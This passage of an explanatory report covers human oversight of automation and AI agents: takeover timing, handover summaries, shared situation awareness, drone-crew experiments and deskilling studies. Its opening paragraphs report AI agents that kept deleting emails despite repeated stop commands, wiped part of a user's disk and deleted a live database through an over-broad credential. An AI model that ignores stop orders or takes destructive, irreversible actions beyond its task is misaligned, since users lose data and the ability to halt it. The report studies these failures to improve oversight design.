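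Other users saw the failure but couldn't stop it in time. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent delete messages from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. Her commands to stop went through the same channel as her ordinary instructions, so the agent could fail to follow them in the same way.

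Whether a user can undo an agent's action depends on what the agent has left intact. Another agent, asked to clear one project's temporary files, deleted a whole section of the user's disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In the nine-second case, the agent used a credential issued for managing web addresses that also allowed it to delete the live database. A narrower credential would have prevented the loss without anyone having to react.

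The clearest numerical difference between high and low autonomy is in incidents where people could see a failure but had no chance to stop it in time. This happened in 60 incidents, 54 of them at high autonomy. It accounts for 22% of the 242 high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the 453 at low autonomy. Wang and colleagues rightly do not treat such counts as rates, because the collections contain only publicly reported failures. The difference also follows partly from the definitions, since an agent that works alone between check-ins gives people fewer chances to intervene.

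The claim about configuration is based on the details of individual cases. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so they also involve newer products than the low-autonomy ones. Nobody ran the same model on the same task with different permissions and check-ins, which is the test Wang and colleagues recommend. Still, the database and inbox cases support the claim well enough without a comparison, because a cleverer user with the same controls could not have done much better.

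### Ways to make a takeover possible

An early warning gives the operator more time to prepare to take over, but an aid can give one only if it can predict when it will reach its limits. A car can warn the driver that its automation will end at the next motorway exit, and the grid aid could warn the operator when its measurements start arriving late. On Air France 447, the first disturbance in the measured speeds came about a second before the autopilot disconnected, so no warning based on those speeds could have helped much. Earlier warnings are also more often unnecessary, so operators learn to ignore them.

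People can ignore justified warnings too. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who died when his car, on Autopilot, drove under a lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

Another remedy is for the aid to give up its functions one at a time. The grid aid could stop opening breakers but keep calculating flows and recommending actions, so that the operator took over the switching before the analysis. She would need to know exactly which functions remained. A function that the aid has withdrawn should stay off until the operator turns it on again. On Air France 447, the flight director came back without the crew asking for it, and its reappearance made its guidance look valid. BEA questioned whether it should return automatically.

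When automation hands back control gradually, the operator must also be able to see this happening. Otherwise the operator gets the whole problem at once, as the crew of the China Airlines 747 did.

A summary at handover shortens the second step. It should state what has failed, what the aid has recently done, how much time is left and which data are unreliable. For the grid operator it might read: "Lost contact with Northfield and Eastgate at 16:05. Breaker positions there unconfirmed. Line 7 disconnects in 40 seconds." If this cut the time she needed to rebuild her situation model from 25 seconds to 10, the total would fall to 45 seconds, which is 5 more than she has. A louder alarm that she noticed in 3 seconds instead of 10 would also cut the total, to 38 seconds.

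People need such summaries from each other as well. When the captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit, the monitoring pilot told him that they did not understand and had "tried everything". BEA concluded that the captain would have needed to ask about the sequence of events, but had no opportunity because the aircraft was already falling fast. A summary prepared by software doesn't depend on a frightened colleague, but it can be wrong if it relies on the data that caused the failure. The driving experiments found no benefit, which is another reason for caution, though a driver may have only a few seconds to read a summary and another operator may have a minute.

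A safe holding state gives the operator more time by slowing the problem down. An automated car might slow and stop, and an agent could keep deleted files recoverable for a day. The grid company could arrange for a large factory to cut its power use automatically whenever the aid hands back control. If this took 30 amperes off Line 7 while the current was rising by 3 amperes a minute, the operator would gain ten minutes.

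An aircraft can't stop in flight, but its crew can hold it in a safe condition. When airspeed readings are unreliable, the procedure is to set the nose angle and engine thrust to precautionary values where necessary, which can keep the aircraft flying safely while the crew works out what has failed. The crew of Air France 447 never called for that procedure. Operators who haven't recognised a failure won't know to put the system into a safe holding state, so it is safer to make that step automatic where possible.

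Holding states have drawbacks. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision, and a factory's owner will want payment for lost production. Holding states also have to work even when the aid isn't working, so the equipment that reduces the factory's load should have its own measurements and controls.

If none of this gives the operator enough time, the company should not count her as a safeguard. If she needs 60 seconds to act and the emergency allows only 40, leaving her formally responsible would protect nobody, and investigators might blame her for a failure she could not have prevented. Separate equipment would have to protect the grid by itself, and the company would have to test it without relying on her to intervene. She could still decide when to reconnect the factory, because that decision can wait until she understands what has happened.

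## Keeping a shared understanding between people and AI systems

An operator who takes back control in time can still do harm if she and the people in the field have different understandings of the grid's condition. Substation staff see things that no sensor reports, and the aid's handover summary will leave those things out unless someone enters them.

### Three accounts of one emergency

On the afternoon described earlier, the aid recommends opening the Northfield breaker to relieve Line 7. The technician has opened the Eastgate breaker by hand and is now repairing the equipment behind it, but a faulty sensor still reports that breaker closed. The hospital has told the operator that its backup generator is out of service.

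| Fact | Operator | Technician | Aid | Who or what needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eastgate breaker is open | Thinks it is closed | Knows | Records it as closed | All three |
| The technician is touching the equipment behind it | Knows only that he is on site | Knows | Has no data | The operator, and the aid if it can switch breakers |
| Line 7 has 16 minutes left | Knows | Doesn't know | Calculates it | The operator and the aid |
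| The hospital has no backup power | Knows | Doesn't know | Has no data | The operator, and the aid as a limit on what it recommends |
| A bolt at Eastgate has seized | Doesn't know | Knows | Has no data | The technician |

Team SA is the degree to which every member has the situation awareness that his or her own job requires. This team falls short because the operator is about to choose a switching action without knowing the position of the Eastgate breaker, and the technician's knowing it doesn't make up for that. Shared SA is the degree to which members hold the same view of the facts that several of them need. It therefore includes the position of the Eastgate breaker but not the seized bolt.

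Shared mental models are lasting knowledge that team members have in common. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, write that these models cover the equipment, the task, the other members, and how the members work together. The operator and the technician both know how power reaches Line 9 and that the technician should phone after opening a breaker by hand. They can share this knowledge and still disagree about whether the breaker is open now.

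Common ground also requires people to know that they share information. Suppose a colleague tells the operator about the open breaker. She and the technician now both know about it, but he doesn't know that she knows, so he can't count on her to leave it open and still has to call her. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" for the process of establishing that a listener has understood what someone said. The National Academies treat common ground as another name for shared SA and note that some researchers have found common ground hard to apply and measure. That complaint is fair, but the distinction between common ground and shared SA matters for the technician's safety.

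### Why nobody should know everything

Sending every fact to everyone would prevent such gaps, but people would spend much of their time listening. Suppose a storm puts 12 repair crews in the field, each reporting five times an hour, and each report takes 20 seconds to hear. A crew leader who listened to the other 11 crews would spend over 18 minutes of every hour doing so. Hearing only the three reports that affected his own equipment would take one minute.

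Separate sources of information also let people catch errors. If the technician looked at the aid's map instead of at the breaker in front of him, all three accounts would wrongly agree that Eastgate was closed. The chart and the radar map on the Royal Majesty agreed for the same reason. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) point out in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that people who work together don't need to know and think the same things. Reconciling different points of view takes effort, but it can improve the result.

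A tester should therefore score agreement and accuracy separately. Suppose the operator and the aid each answer ten questions about the grid. Both are right on six, only the operator is right on one, only the aid is right on another, and both give the same wrong answer to the remaining two. They agree on eight questions but share a correct view of only six. The two shared errors are the most dangerous, because the operator sees no disagreement that would prompt a check.

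### Where a team's awareness lies

Endsley treats awareness as something in individual minds. A tester who follows her approach asks each person SAGAT questions about what their job requires them to know, then compares their answers on the facts they all need. The usual remedy for mismatches is a better display. The National Academies suggest displays that let one person see what another is looking at and what it means for that person's work, with filters to hide this information when it isn't useful. For example, the operator could switch on a layer that showed where crews were working and which equipment had to stay de-energized for them.

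In 2006, Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed a different account, distributed SA, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Each part holds different information, and the system works if the right information reaches each part when it is needed. Researchers interview people and study their communications, then draw a network of who or what holds each piece of information and where it goes. For the Eastgate breaker, the network would show information at the substation that has no route into the aid's records. The company could add a route, such as an electronic tag that the technician hangs on the breaker.

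Endsley has objected that equipment can hold information without being aware of anything. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty displayed the code for dead reckoning for a day and a half. A network could help a designer by showing exactly where that information stopped. But describing the whole ship as aware of the failure would hide the most important fact about it, that no one on the bridge knew it had happened.

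Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, work from a third account, interactive team cognition. On this view, a team's thinking consists of its communication and coordination, so a researcher should study those directly. In their laboratory, three people fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. The navigator sends information about the next target (at time I), the pilot and the photographer negotiate height and speed (N), and the photographer reports whether the picture was good (F). The researchers calculate a coordination score,

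κ = (F − I)/(F − N).

If these events happen at minutes 0, 2 and 5, κ is 5/3, or about 1.7. If the navigator sends the information at minute 3, after the other two have started negotiating, κ falls to 2/3. A single score doesn't show whether the team did well, so the researchers study how the scores change from target to target. On this account, one remedy would be to practice passing information at the right time, including during unexpected events.

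One of Cooke's experiments offers some support for this view. Twenty crews improved from an average score of 174 on their first mission to 268 on their fifth, but the members' knowledge of the task became no more alike. The researchers tested that knowledge by asking people how closely terms such as "altitude" and "zoom" were related. However, these ratings measure lasting knowledge, so they would have missed any improvement in how well the members kept a shared view of the current mission.

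Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) also criticised the idea that "knowledge in common" explains coordination, arguing that people in realistically complex work "share activities and not merely concepts". They counted common ground, communities of practice and social capital as parts of awareness. The technician's confidence that the operator will keep his equipment de-energised may well depend on years of working under the same rules, which a list of shared facts would not capture.

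A company can use all three accounts. If it reproduced the Eastgate emergency in a simulator, questions would show that the operator was wrong about the breaker's position. A network would show that the aid had no way to get the correct position. A record of the calls might show that the technician had reported the breaker to a busy colleague who never passed the message on. Each finding suggests a different fix, and the company would probably need more than one.

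### What each side has to track

The National Academies say that people and AI systems both need to keep their models of the task and its surroundings, their teammate, and their own condition up to date. The committee uses "self-awareness" for an AI system's record of its own performance and limits, and says the term doesn't mean consciousness.

| Subject | What the operator tracks | What the aid's software tracks |
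|---|---|---|
| Environment | Loads, weather, crews, the hospital | Measured currents and recorded breaker positions |
| Task | Which switching is under way, and who is doing it | Which recommendations she has accepted, rejected or replaced |
| Teammate | The aid's mode, data and known weaknesses | Whether she has opened the warning, and how busy she seems to be |
| Own limits | Tiredness, lack of practice | Missing measurements, conditions unlike those in its tests |

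The two accounts differ for several reasons. The aid receives measurements of current from hundreds of sensors, while the technician can see the gap between the contacts of one breaker. The aid might recalculate the flows every two seconds, so an operator who looks away for three minutes would miss 90 calculations. It may rank switching actions only by the overloads they relieve, although she would accept a small overload to protect the hospital. Software may also misinterpret what people say. If the technician reports that Eastgate is "clear", he may mean that he has moved away from the equipment, but a program that turns calls into data could record that a fault has ended.

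Giving the aid a model of the operator seems reasonable, since the aid could then hold back minor messages when she is busy. The National Academies list two open questions about this: whether it improves performance, and which facts about a person would be worth tracking. They also ask how people would keep up with the resulting changes in the aid's behaviour.

That second question matters because people draw conclusions from silence. Klein and colleagues explain that a shared routine lets one person infer something from what another has not done. Suppose the aid's software learns that the operator nearly always rejects its recommendations after manual switching, and stops making them. Unaware of the change, she takes the empty screen to mean that no line needs relief. Both have adapted sensibly to past behaviour, but the operator no longer gets a warning. A visible note that the aid has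 stopped giving advice would prevent this error.

### Repairing a difference

The technician realises that the operator may not know he opened the Eastgate breaker by hand at 15:05, so he calls to tell her and warns that her screen may still show it closed. She repeats the message but says "Northfield" by mistake, because she has been looking at Northfield for ten minutes. He corrects her, and she repeats it again. They agree that she will enter the true position in the aid and block any switching that could make his equipment live, and that he will not close the breaker until she calls back.

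Leaving out the last step can undo the others. One of the copilots of Air France 447 silently took control back from the other, so the two could have agreed about every instrument and still worked against each other.

Klein and colleagues divide receiving a message into four steps, which they take from the psychologist Herbert Clark. The receiver has to attend to the message, perceive what it contains, understand it and act on it. Evidence of a later step is also evidence of the earlier ones. If the operator says only "OK", the technician learns that she noticed his call. If she says that she will look for another way to relieve Line 7, he can infer that she heard the message and understood what it means for the grid.

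The operator can check the aid in the same way. A confirmation light shows that the software received her entry, but a new calculation in which no power flows through Eastgate is much better evidence that the software used it. A language model's fluent reply that it has understood is about as informative as "OK". She could ask it what the current on Line 9 would be with Eastgate open, if she has another way to check the answer.

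These exchanges depend on broader conditions. Klein and colleagues name three requirements for joint activity: the parties must be able to predict one another's actions, have enough common ground, and be able to redirect one another. These requirements rest on what they call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement that the parties will support the coordination, repair misunderstandings, and tell one another if they intend to drop out.

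In one example, Bob follows Alice home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If they arranged this only through a friend, each may be unsure what the other has agreed to. Bob may see Alice turn into side streets, decide that she is lost and leave. Alice may see him take a wrong turn and assume that he now knows the way. Even with a clear agreement, Alice has to drive more slowly and avoid shortcuts that Bob could not follow.

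An aid that meets the same requirements will sometimes be slower too. It might delay a breaker operation until the operator has acknowledged it, or choose a familiar switching sequence over a slightly better one that she could not have predicted. The requirement to announce a withdrawal would have helped on the Royal Majesty, whose receiver barely signalled that it had stopped measuring positions. Designers can build that behaviour into software, but software can't make a promise in the sense that Alice can, so the company has to make the promise and test whether the aid behaves as promised.

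### A software pilot in a drone crew

Cooke's laboratory also tested teams in which software was a full member. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a program to replace the pilot in the three-person drone crew. The program was based on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and reasoning, and had about 2,400 rules and a 58,000-word vocabulary for reading and writing text messages. It was much less flexible than today's language models, so the researchers gave the human members templates for their messages to it.

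Cooke and colleagues compared 30 crews, each with a human navigator and a human photographer. In ten crews, the program was the pilot. In ten control crews, the pilot was a person as new to the task as the other two members. In the last ten, a trained researcher flew the drone and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Every crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes each. The table gives the averages. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports the same comparison.

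| Measure | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork, as observers rated it (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates between members | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

In normal conditions, crews with the software pilot did about as well overall as crews with a novice pilot, and chance could explain the difference in their mission scores. But the crews with the software pilot handled each target less efficiently. Their mission scores also dropped from the first mission to the last, and only crews with the expert pilot improved.

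The program could fly well enough when simple programs filled the other two roles. It scored 889 in 120 such test runs, above the human pilots' average of 767. With people in those roles it averaged 608, and its scores varied much more than a human pilot's. A supplier who showed the grid company only tests with simulated operators could likewise make its system look better than it would be with real ones.

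Cooke and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to how teammates shared information. In an effective team, members volunteer information that others will need ("pushing") and rely less on asking for it ("pulling"). The software pilot could communicate what it needed but did not anticipate what its partners would need. Crews with the software pilot exchanged the fewest status updates and repeated requests most often.

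The counts only partly support the researchers' summary that the crews with software asked for information more than they volunteered it. These crews averaged 5.5 questions about other members' status in the first mission and 5.8 in the last, while the control crews' average fell from 14.2 to 7.4. The crews with software asked fewer questions than the control crews throughout. They differed from the control crews in that they volunteered little information and did not change with experience.

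The mission scores also leave out some of the program's worst failures. In four of the 50 missions, it stopped responding to its partners even when they wrote to it correctly and on time. The researchers treated those crew scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates. That is defensible in a study of how people work with a functioning program, but a company that wants to know how a crew would do with this program as its pilot would need to count those missions too.

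The researchers tested how crews responded to disruptions by introducing "roadblocks", such as an unexpected new target. The odds of overcoming one were about four times as high with an expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the software. The difference between the novice and the software was not significant.

Cooke and colleagues measure team SA by success at these roadblocks. On Endsley's account, this measures performance, because a crew that noticed the new target but ran out of time would score the same as one that never noticed it. The experiment therefore shows that crews with the software coped badly with surprises, but not whether their members held different views of the situation.

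In later work, the same laboratory had a person imitate a software pilot and staged failures over ten missions. Crews got better at overcoming errors in their displays but worse at overcoming failures of the pilot itself. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, also had a person imitate the pilot and found that low-performing crews trusted the supposed agent less than other crews did. Low trust may have harmed their work, or poor results may have lowered their trust.

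A 2026 review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, also reports that teams with autonomous members score lower on coordinated awareness and have more trouble reorganising after a new event. But much of the research it describes also concerns remotely piloted aircraft, so it adds less independent support than it might seem to.

The most useful lesson for designers comes from the expert-pilot crews, where changing one member's communication habits improved the whole crew. Cooke and colleagues suggest that software with those habits could help train teams, but they had not built it, and a person played the expert. The grid company could still copy part of the behaviour cheaply by having its aid tell the operator when an assumption behind its advice changes, without waiting for her to ask.

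### Language models and many agents

Current AI agents can write to people without templates, but they make it harder to maintain a shared understanding. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of uncertainty. An agent may change its plan while carrying it out. It may make a convincing statement with little evidence. Its behaviour may also change between uses, because someone has updated the model or given it new tools, or because it has stored information about the user.

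Theories of team situation awareness usually assume that repeated communication brings teammates' accounts of a situation closer together. Lou and colleagues argue that with AI agents it can drive them further apart. For example, an agent might mistakenly write in its log that Eastgate is closed, then reread that log before each new report. An operator who sees the statement in five reports may take the repetition as confirmation, though all five rely on the same mistaken entry. The article is conceptual and includes no experiment measuring how often this happens.

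Some experiments with language models don't measure shared situation awareness. Oveisi and Manjunatha's rescue experiment and Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment didn't, so the results in either could be good even if the people and the AI understood the situation differently.

Researchers could measure shared SA more directly by putting the same SAGAT questions to the person and the model. Because the model is software, a tester can question a copy of its current state and then discard the copy, so the questions don't affect the rest of the trial. But a model's answer may not match the information that determines its next action, so the tester should also check whether the model's actions are consistent with its answers.

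The problem grows when one person supervises many agents. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines a person can manage with a figure called fan-out. If a machine can work alone for a time A and then needs attention for a time B,

fan-out = A/B + 1.

If agents work for ten minutes and then need two minutes of attention, one operator could manage six. This estimate assumes that she turns to each agent as soon as it needs her. In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell accounted for the time that drones spend waiting, including the time before the operator notices that one needs attention. If waits average three minutes in this example, fan-out falls to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3. In their simulation, waiting reduced the estimate by up to 67%, and loss of SA was the main source of delay.

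Cummings and Mitchell inferred that loss from how late operators responded, and did not test whether people and software agreed about the situation. An operator who attends to every agent on time may still misunderstand what each is doing. Agreement among the agents is also weak evidence that they are right, because six agents that read the same faulty breaker record will all report that Eastgate is closed.

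### Is an AI system a teammate?

Some researchers think the word "teammate" encourages misunderstanding. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, which people rely on when they trust a teammate. They thought it would be better to build robots that complement people. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that the metaphor leads designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do well, and that it blurs responsibility. He prefers powerful tools under human control, with people accountable for the results.

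In the Eastgate emergency, a human colleague who saw a technician's van outside the substation would probably wonder whether it was safe to switch anything there. An operator who thinks of the aid as a colleague may expect the same caution from it, even though the software has no data about vans. If the technician is hurt, the company can't discipline the aid, and calling it a team member may make it harder to see who approved its use.

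The National Academies argue for the team approach on practical grounds. They expect AI systems to anticipate people's needs, provide backup, keep their goals in line with their human teammates' goals, and report their progress. Designers then have to consider what each side knows about the task and about the other, which they could overlook if they thought of the software as a tool. The approach also draws on existing methods for finding out what team members need to know and measuring whether they know it.

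Lyons and colleagues add a psychological argument for designing machines to support the social habits people use with each other. A pilot who readily trusts an autopilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a human wingman. The autopilot's behavior is predictable and easy to check, but the pilot has to believe that the drone will help when needed. Lyons and colleagues think people rely on their social habits to handle that kind of dependence.

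They also cite an experiment that could count against their argument. People directing a drone were twice as likely to follow a suggested change of route when the software showed its reasons, and their compliance no longer depended on how much they trusted the software. At least in that task, people seem to have needed an explanation more than a social relationship.

Experiments that change only what people believe about a teammate give mixed results. Cooke and colleagues told half of 20 drone crews that their pilot was a computer, though all the pilots were people. Those crews liked the pilot more and reported less workload by the last mission, but they performed no better or worse. They also made more suggestions (696 against 511), though chance could explain the difference. When asked afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers in this group said they had suspected the pilot was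 human. The question was leading, but the deception may not have worked well.

In *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, people who thought a teammate was artificial did worse overall but better on the hardest task. The belief also changed how well they felt the team thought together, but it had no significant effect on how similar their mental models were. This gives the critics some support, since it suggests that a label can change people's impression of shared understanding without changing how much they share.

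The two sides disagree less about design than about the word "teammate". A tool can give information without being asked, as every alarm does, and the committee's methods work whatever the company calls its software. The grid company could analyse the operator, the technician and the aid as a team, while its written procedures name the person who decides when equipment may become live. It could also test the label before using it in training. The company would give two groups of operators the same aid, describe it to one group as a teammate and to the other as a tool, and count how many in each group accepted the recommendation that assumed Eastgate was closed.

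## Preserving knowledge of the system over months and years

When the technician reports that the Eastgate breaker is open, the report won't help the operator much unless she knows how the open breaker affects the power on Line 9. That knowledge is part of her mental model of the grid, which can fade over years of relying on a decision aid, or never form.

### Three operators with the same wrong answer

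Suppose a tester asks three operators what would happen to Line 7 if Line 9 failed, and all three get it wrong. Ruth doesn't know that the aid opened a breaker ten minutes ago. Owen used to work out such answers every day, but for the past five years the aid has done it for him. Dana joined after the aid arrived and has never worked one out.

The tester can tell Ruth, Owen and Dana apart by giving them the current breaker positions and asking again. Ruth now answers correctly, but Owen and Dana are still wrong. Owen will probably recover after a few hours with old cases, because people usually relearn things faster than they first learned them. Dana needs someone to teach her from the beginning. A better display would help Ruth far more than the other two.

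Dana's problem affects more operators every year. If the company has 20 operators and replaces the two longest-serving ones each year, then after five years half of them will have trained with the aid, and after ten years all of them will have. The company may not notice for a while, because Dana can ask Owen. Refresher courses are also designed for people who have already learned the material. Bainbridge reported the same worry about process plants in 1983, when there was little evidence to test it.

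### What airline pilots kept

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers removed different parts of the automation and recorded what went wrong.

The pilots could still fly by hand. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot on, 23% when they moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director, and 15% when they flew from the basic instruments. Chance could explain these differences. Results did not depend detectably on recent practice, although only two pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Their skills were a little rusty in the busy minutes after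 an abandoned landing, when the rate of speed errors reached 38% in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight management computer. Fifteen of the 16 correctly tuned the older radio beacons, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point where they should abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no significant error. The others went wrong when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science, a news service.

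The researchers also switched off the automatic warnings and staged three instrument failures. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare a faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 followed the false speeds until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

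Practice explains only part of this pattern. The pilots rarely practised flying from basic instruments and never practised navigating by beacon, yet only the navigation suffered badly. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees kept most of their hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures.

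Paying attention to the automation may slow this loss. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their navigation skills unless they follow what the computer is doing. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who daydream in a simulator may also be less careful in general.

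The experiment also can't prove that automation caused a loss, because nobody had tested these pilots before they began using it. Navigating may just have been the harder test. The 1971 experiment is better evidence on that point, since it measured the same people before and after the break.

If operators are like pilots, Owen will still find the right breaker on the screen and open it correctly after years with the aid, but he will have lost the ability to keep track of where the power is flowing. A test of whether he can operate the equipment would not detect that loss.

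### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI aids mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such an aid in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the aid was on. They compared examinations from the three months before the aid was introduced with those from the three months after.

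| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the aid arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the aid off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the aid on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the aid, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

No centre went without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall in detection. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the UK Science Media Centre that the extra workload might be responsible (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients may also have differed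 in ways that age and sex don't capture, since the researchers did not know why 37% of them had been referred. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

A simple loss of skill does not easily explain the result with the aid on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Yet these doctors found adenomas slightly less often with the aid than they had without it a few months earlier, though chance could explain that difference. Either the doctors had become so much less careful that the aid could not make up for it, or fewer of the later patients had adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and argue that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whom AI had already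 made worse.

Even if the aid did cause the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. That would be a change in how they searched, and it might reverse within weeks. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this explanation.

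In a comment published with the study and quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The evidence is weak, and Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that their findings don't mean doctors should avoid AI.

### Learning something new with an AI assistant

All the doctors had learned to find adenomas before they had an aid, so their results apply to Owen rather than Dana. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

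The people who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though the researchers report the difference as 17%. The AI users did not finish significantly faster. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most when supervising an AI system. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three against one, and had to solve them.

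How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Seven people asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as people without AI. Four had it write all the code and averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, and they averaged 24% and were also the slowest. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested or more able. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, also draws no causal conclusion from these groups.

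The programmer Tom Smykowski, quoted by InfoQ (2026), objected that the experiment measures how people learn new things with AI, not how AI affects programmers in general. He is right, so the experiment is more relevant to new staff, who are still acquiring a mental model, than to experienced ones. We can't infer from it how well control-room operators would learn, because they train for months with instructors and have to pass examinations. The programmers had about an hour, were told to work quickly and took the quiz straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant. They expect AI agents, which leave people less to do, to have a larger effect.

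*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (Martin-Lopez et al., 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 69 students, researchers and developers wrote code both with and without AI. With AI, they completed more than twice as much of the task, but their median score on questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%.

Operators can also learn from decision aids. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found in *Generative AI at Work* that call-centre staff who had used an AI assistant still worked faster during its outages than they had before they started using it. They had presumably learned good answers by reading its suggestions. This kind of learning may help staff who can reuse answers more than it helps operators of a grid whose state is different every time.

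### What a company can do

The company has several ways to keep its operators' knowledge alive. They preserve different things, and each can fail without anyone noticing.

| Measure | What it preserves | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without the aid | Working out where power will flow and choosing an action | Slower response to overloads | Operators do it only in quiet hours |
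| Simulator sessions with rare failures | Diagnosis, and the habit of checking the aid | Simulator time, instructors and cover for shifts | Operators handle rehearsed failures well and new ones badly |
| Predicting before seeing the advice | Understanding and projection | About a minute per prediction | Predictions become less accurate, or always look the same |
| Rotation to substations and planning | Knowledge of the equipment and how crews use it | Extra staff, and less time in the control room | Returning operators can't explain what a crew's report means for the grid |
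| Debriefing after unusual events | Lessons that only one shift has learned | An hour or so for each event | Another shift makes the same mistake |

During scheduled work without the aid, operators have to do the thinking themselves as well as carry out the actions. Casner and colleagues warn that following the flight director's commands by hand probably doesn't keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. Likewise, an operator who opens breakers by hand on the aid's recommendation practises the physical task, which she is least likely to forget, without practising how to decide which breakers to open.

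Real overloads are also too rare to provide enough practice. In the earlier cost example, an overload cost $4,000 more if the operator chose the action than if a working aid acted by itself. If the company had about 100 overloads a year and left ten to its 20 operators, it would pay an extra $40,000, and each operator would get one turn every two years. The people in the 1971 experiment had become worse after four months, so most practice has to take place in a simulator.

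Simulator sessions need to cover a variety of failures. In Casner's experiment, seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but those seven handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. But with so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the training.

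Asking operators to predict the aid's advice before they see it takes little effort and produces a record of how well they understand the grid. Someone should mark the predictions against the action that later analysis shows was right, because the aid can be wrong. Suppose Owen makes four predictions a shift and works 15 shifts a month. One month's 60 predictions are too few to tell whether a fall from 80% to 70% correct is more than chance, but comparing one three-month period with the next would usually be enough. Budzyń and colleagues suggest techniques of this kind as a possible remedy for deskilling. The experiments described earlier measured only how such techniques affected decisions made at the time, so their effect on skill over several years is still unknown.

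Operators learn things from rotation and debriefing that they don't learn in the control room. An operator who has spent a month at Eastgate knows how long a seized bolt can delay a repair, and will plan for it. In a debriefing, before they see the records, operators can write down what they believed at each moment, so that hindsight doesn't change their account. If the debriefing turns into a search for someone to blame, they will stop admitting what they misunderstood.

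### Training with failures of the aid

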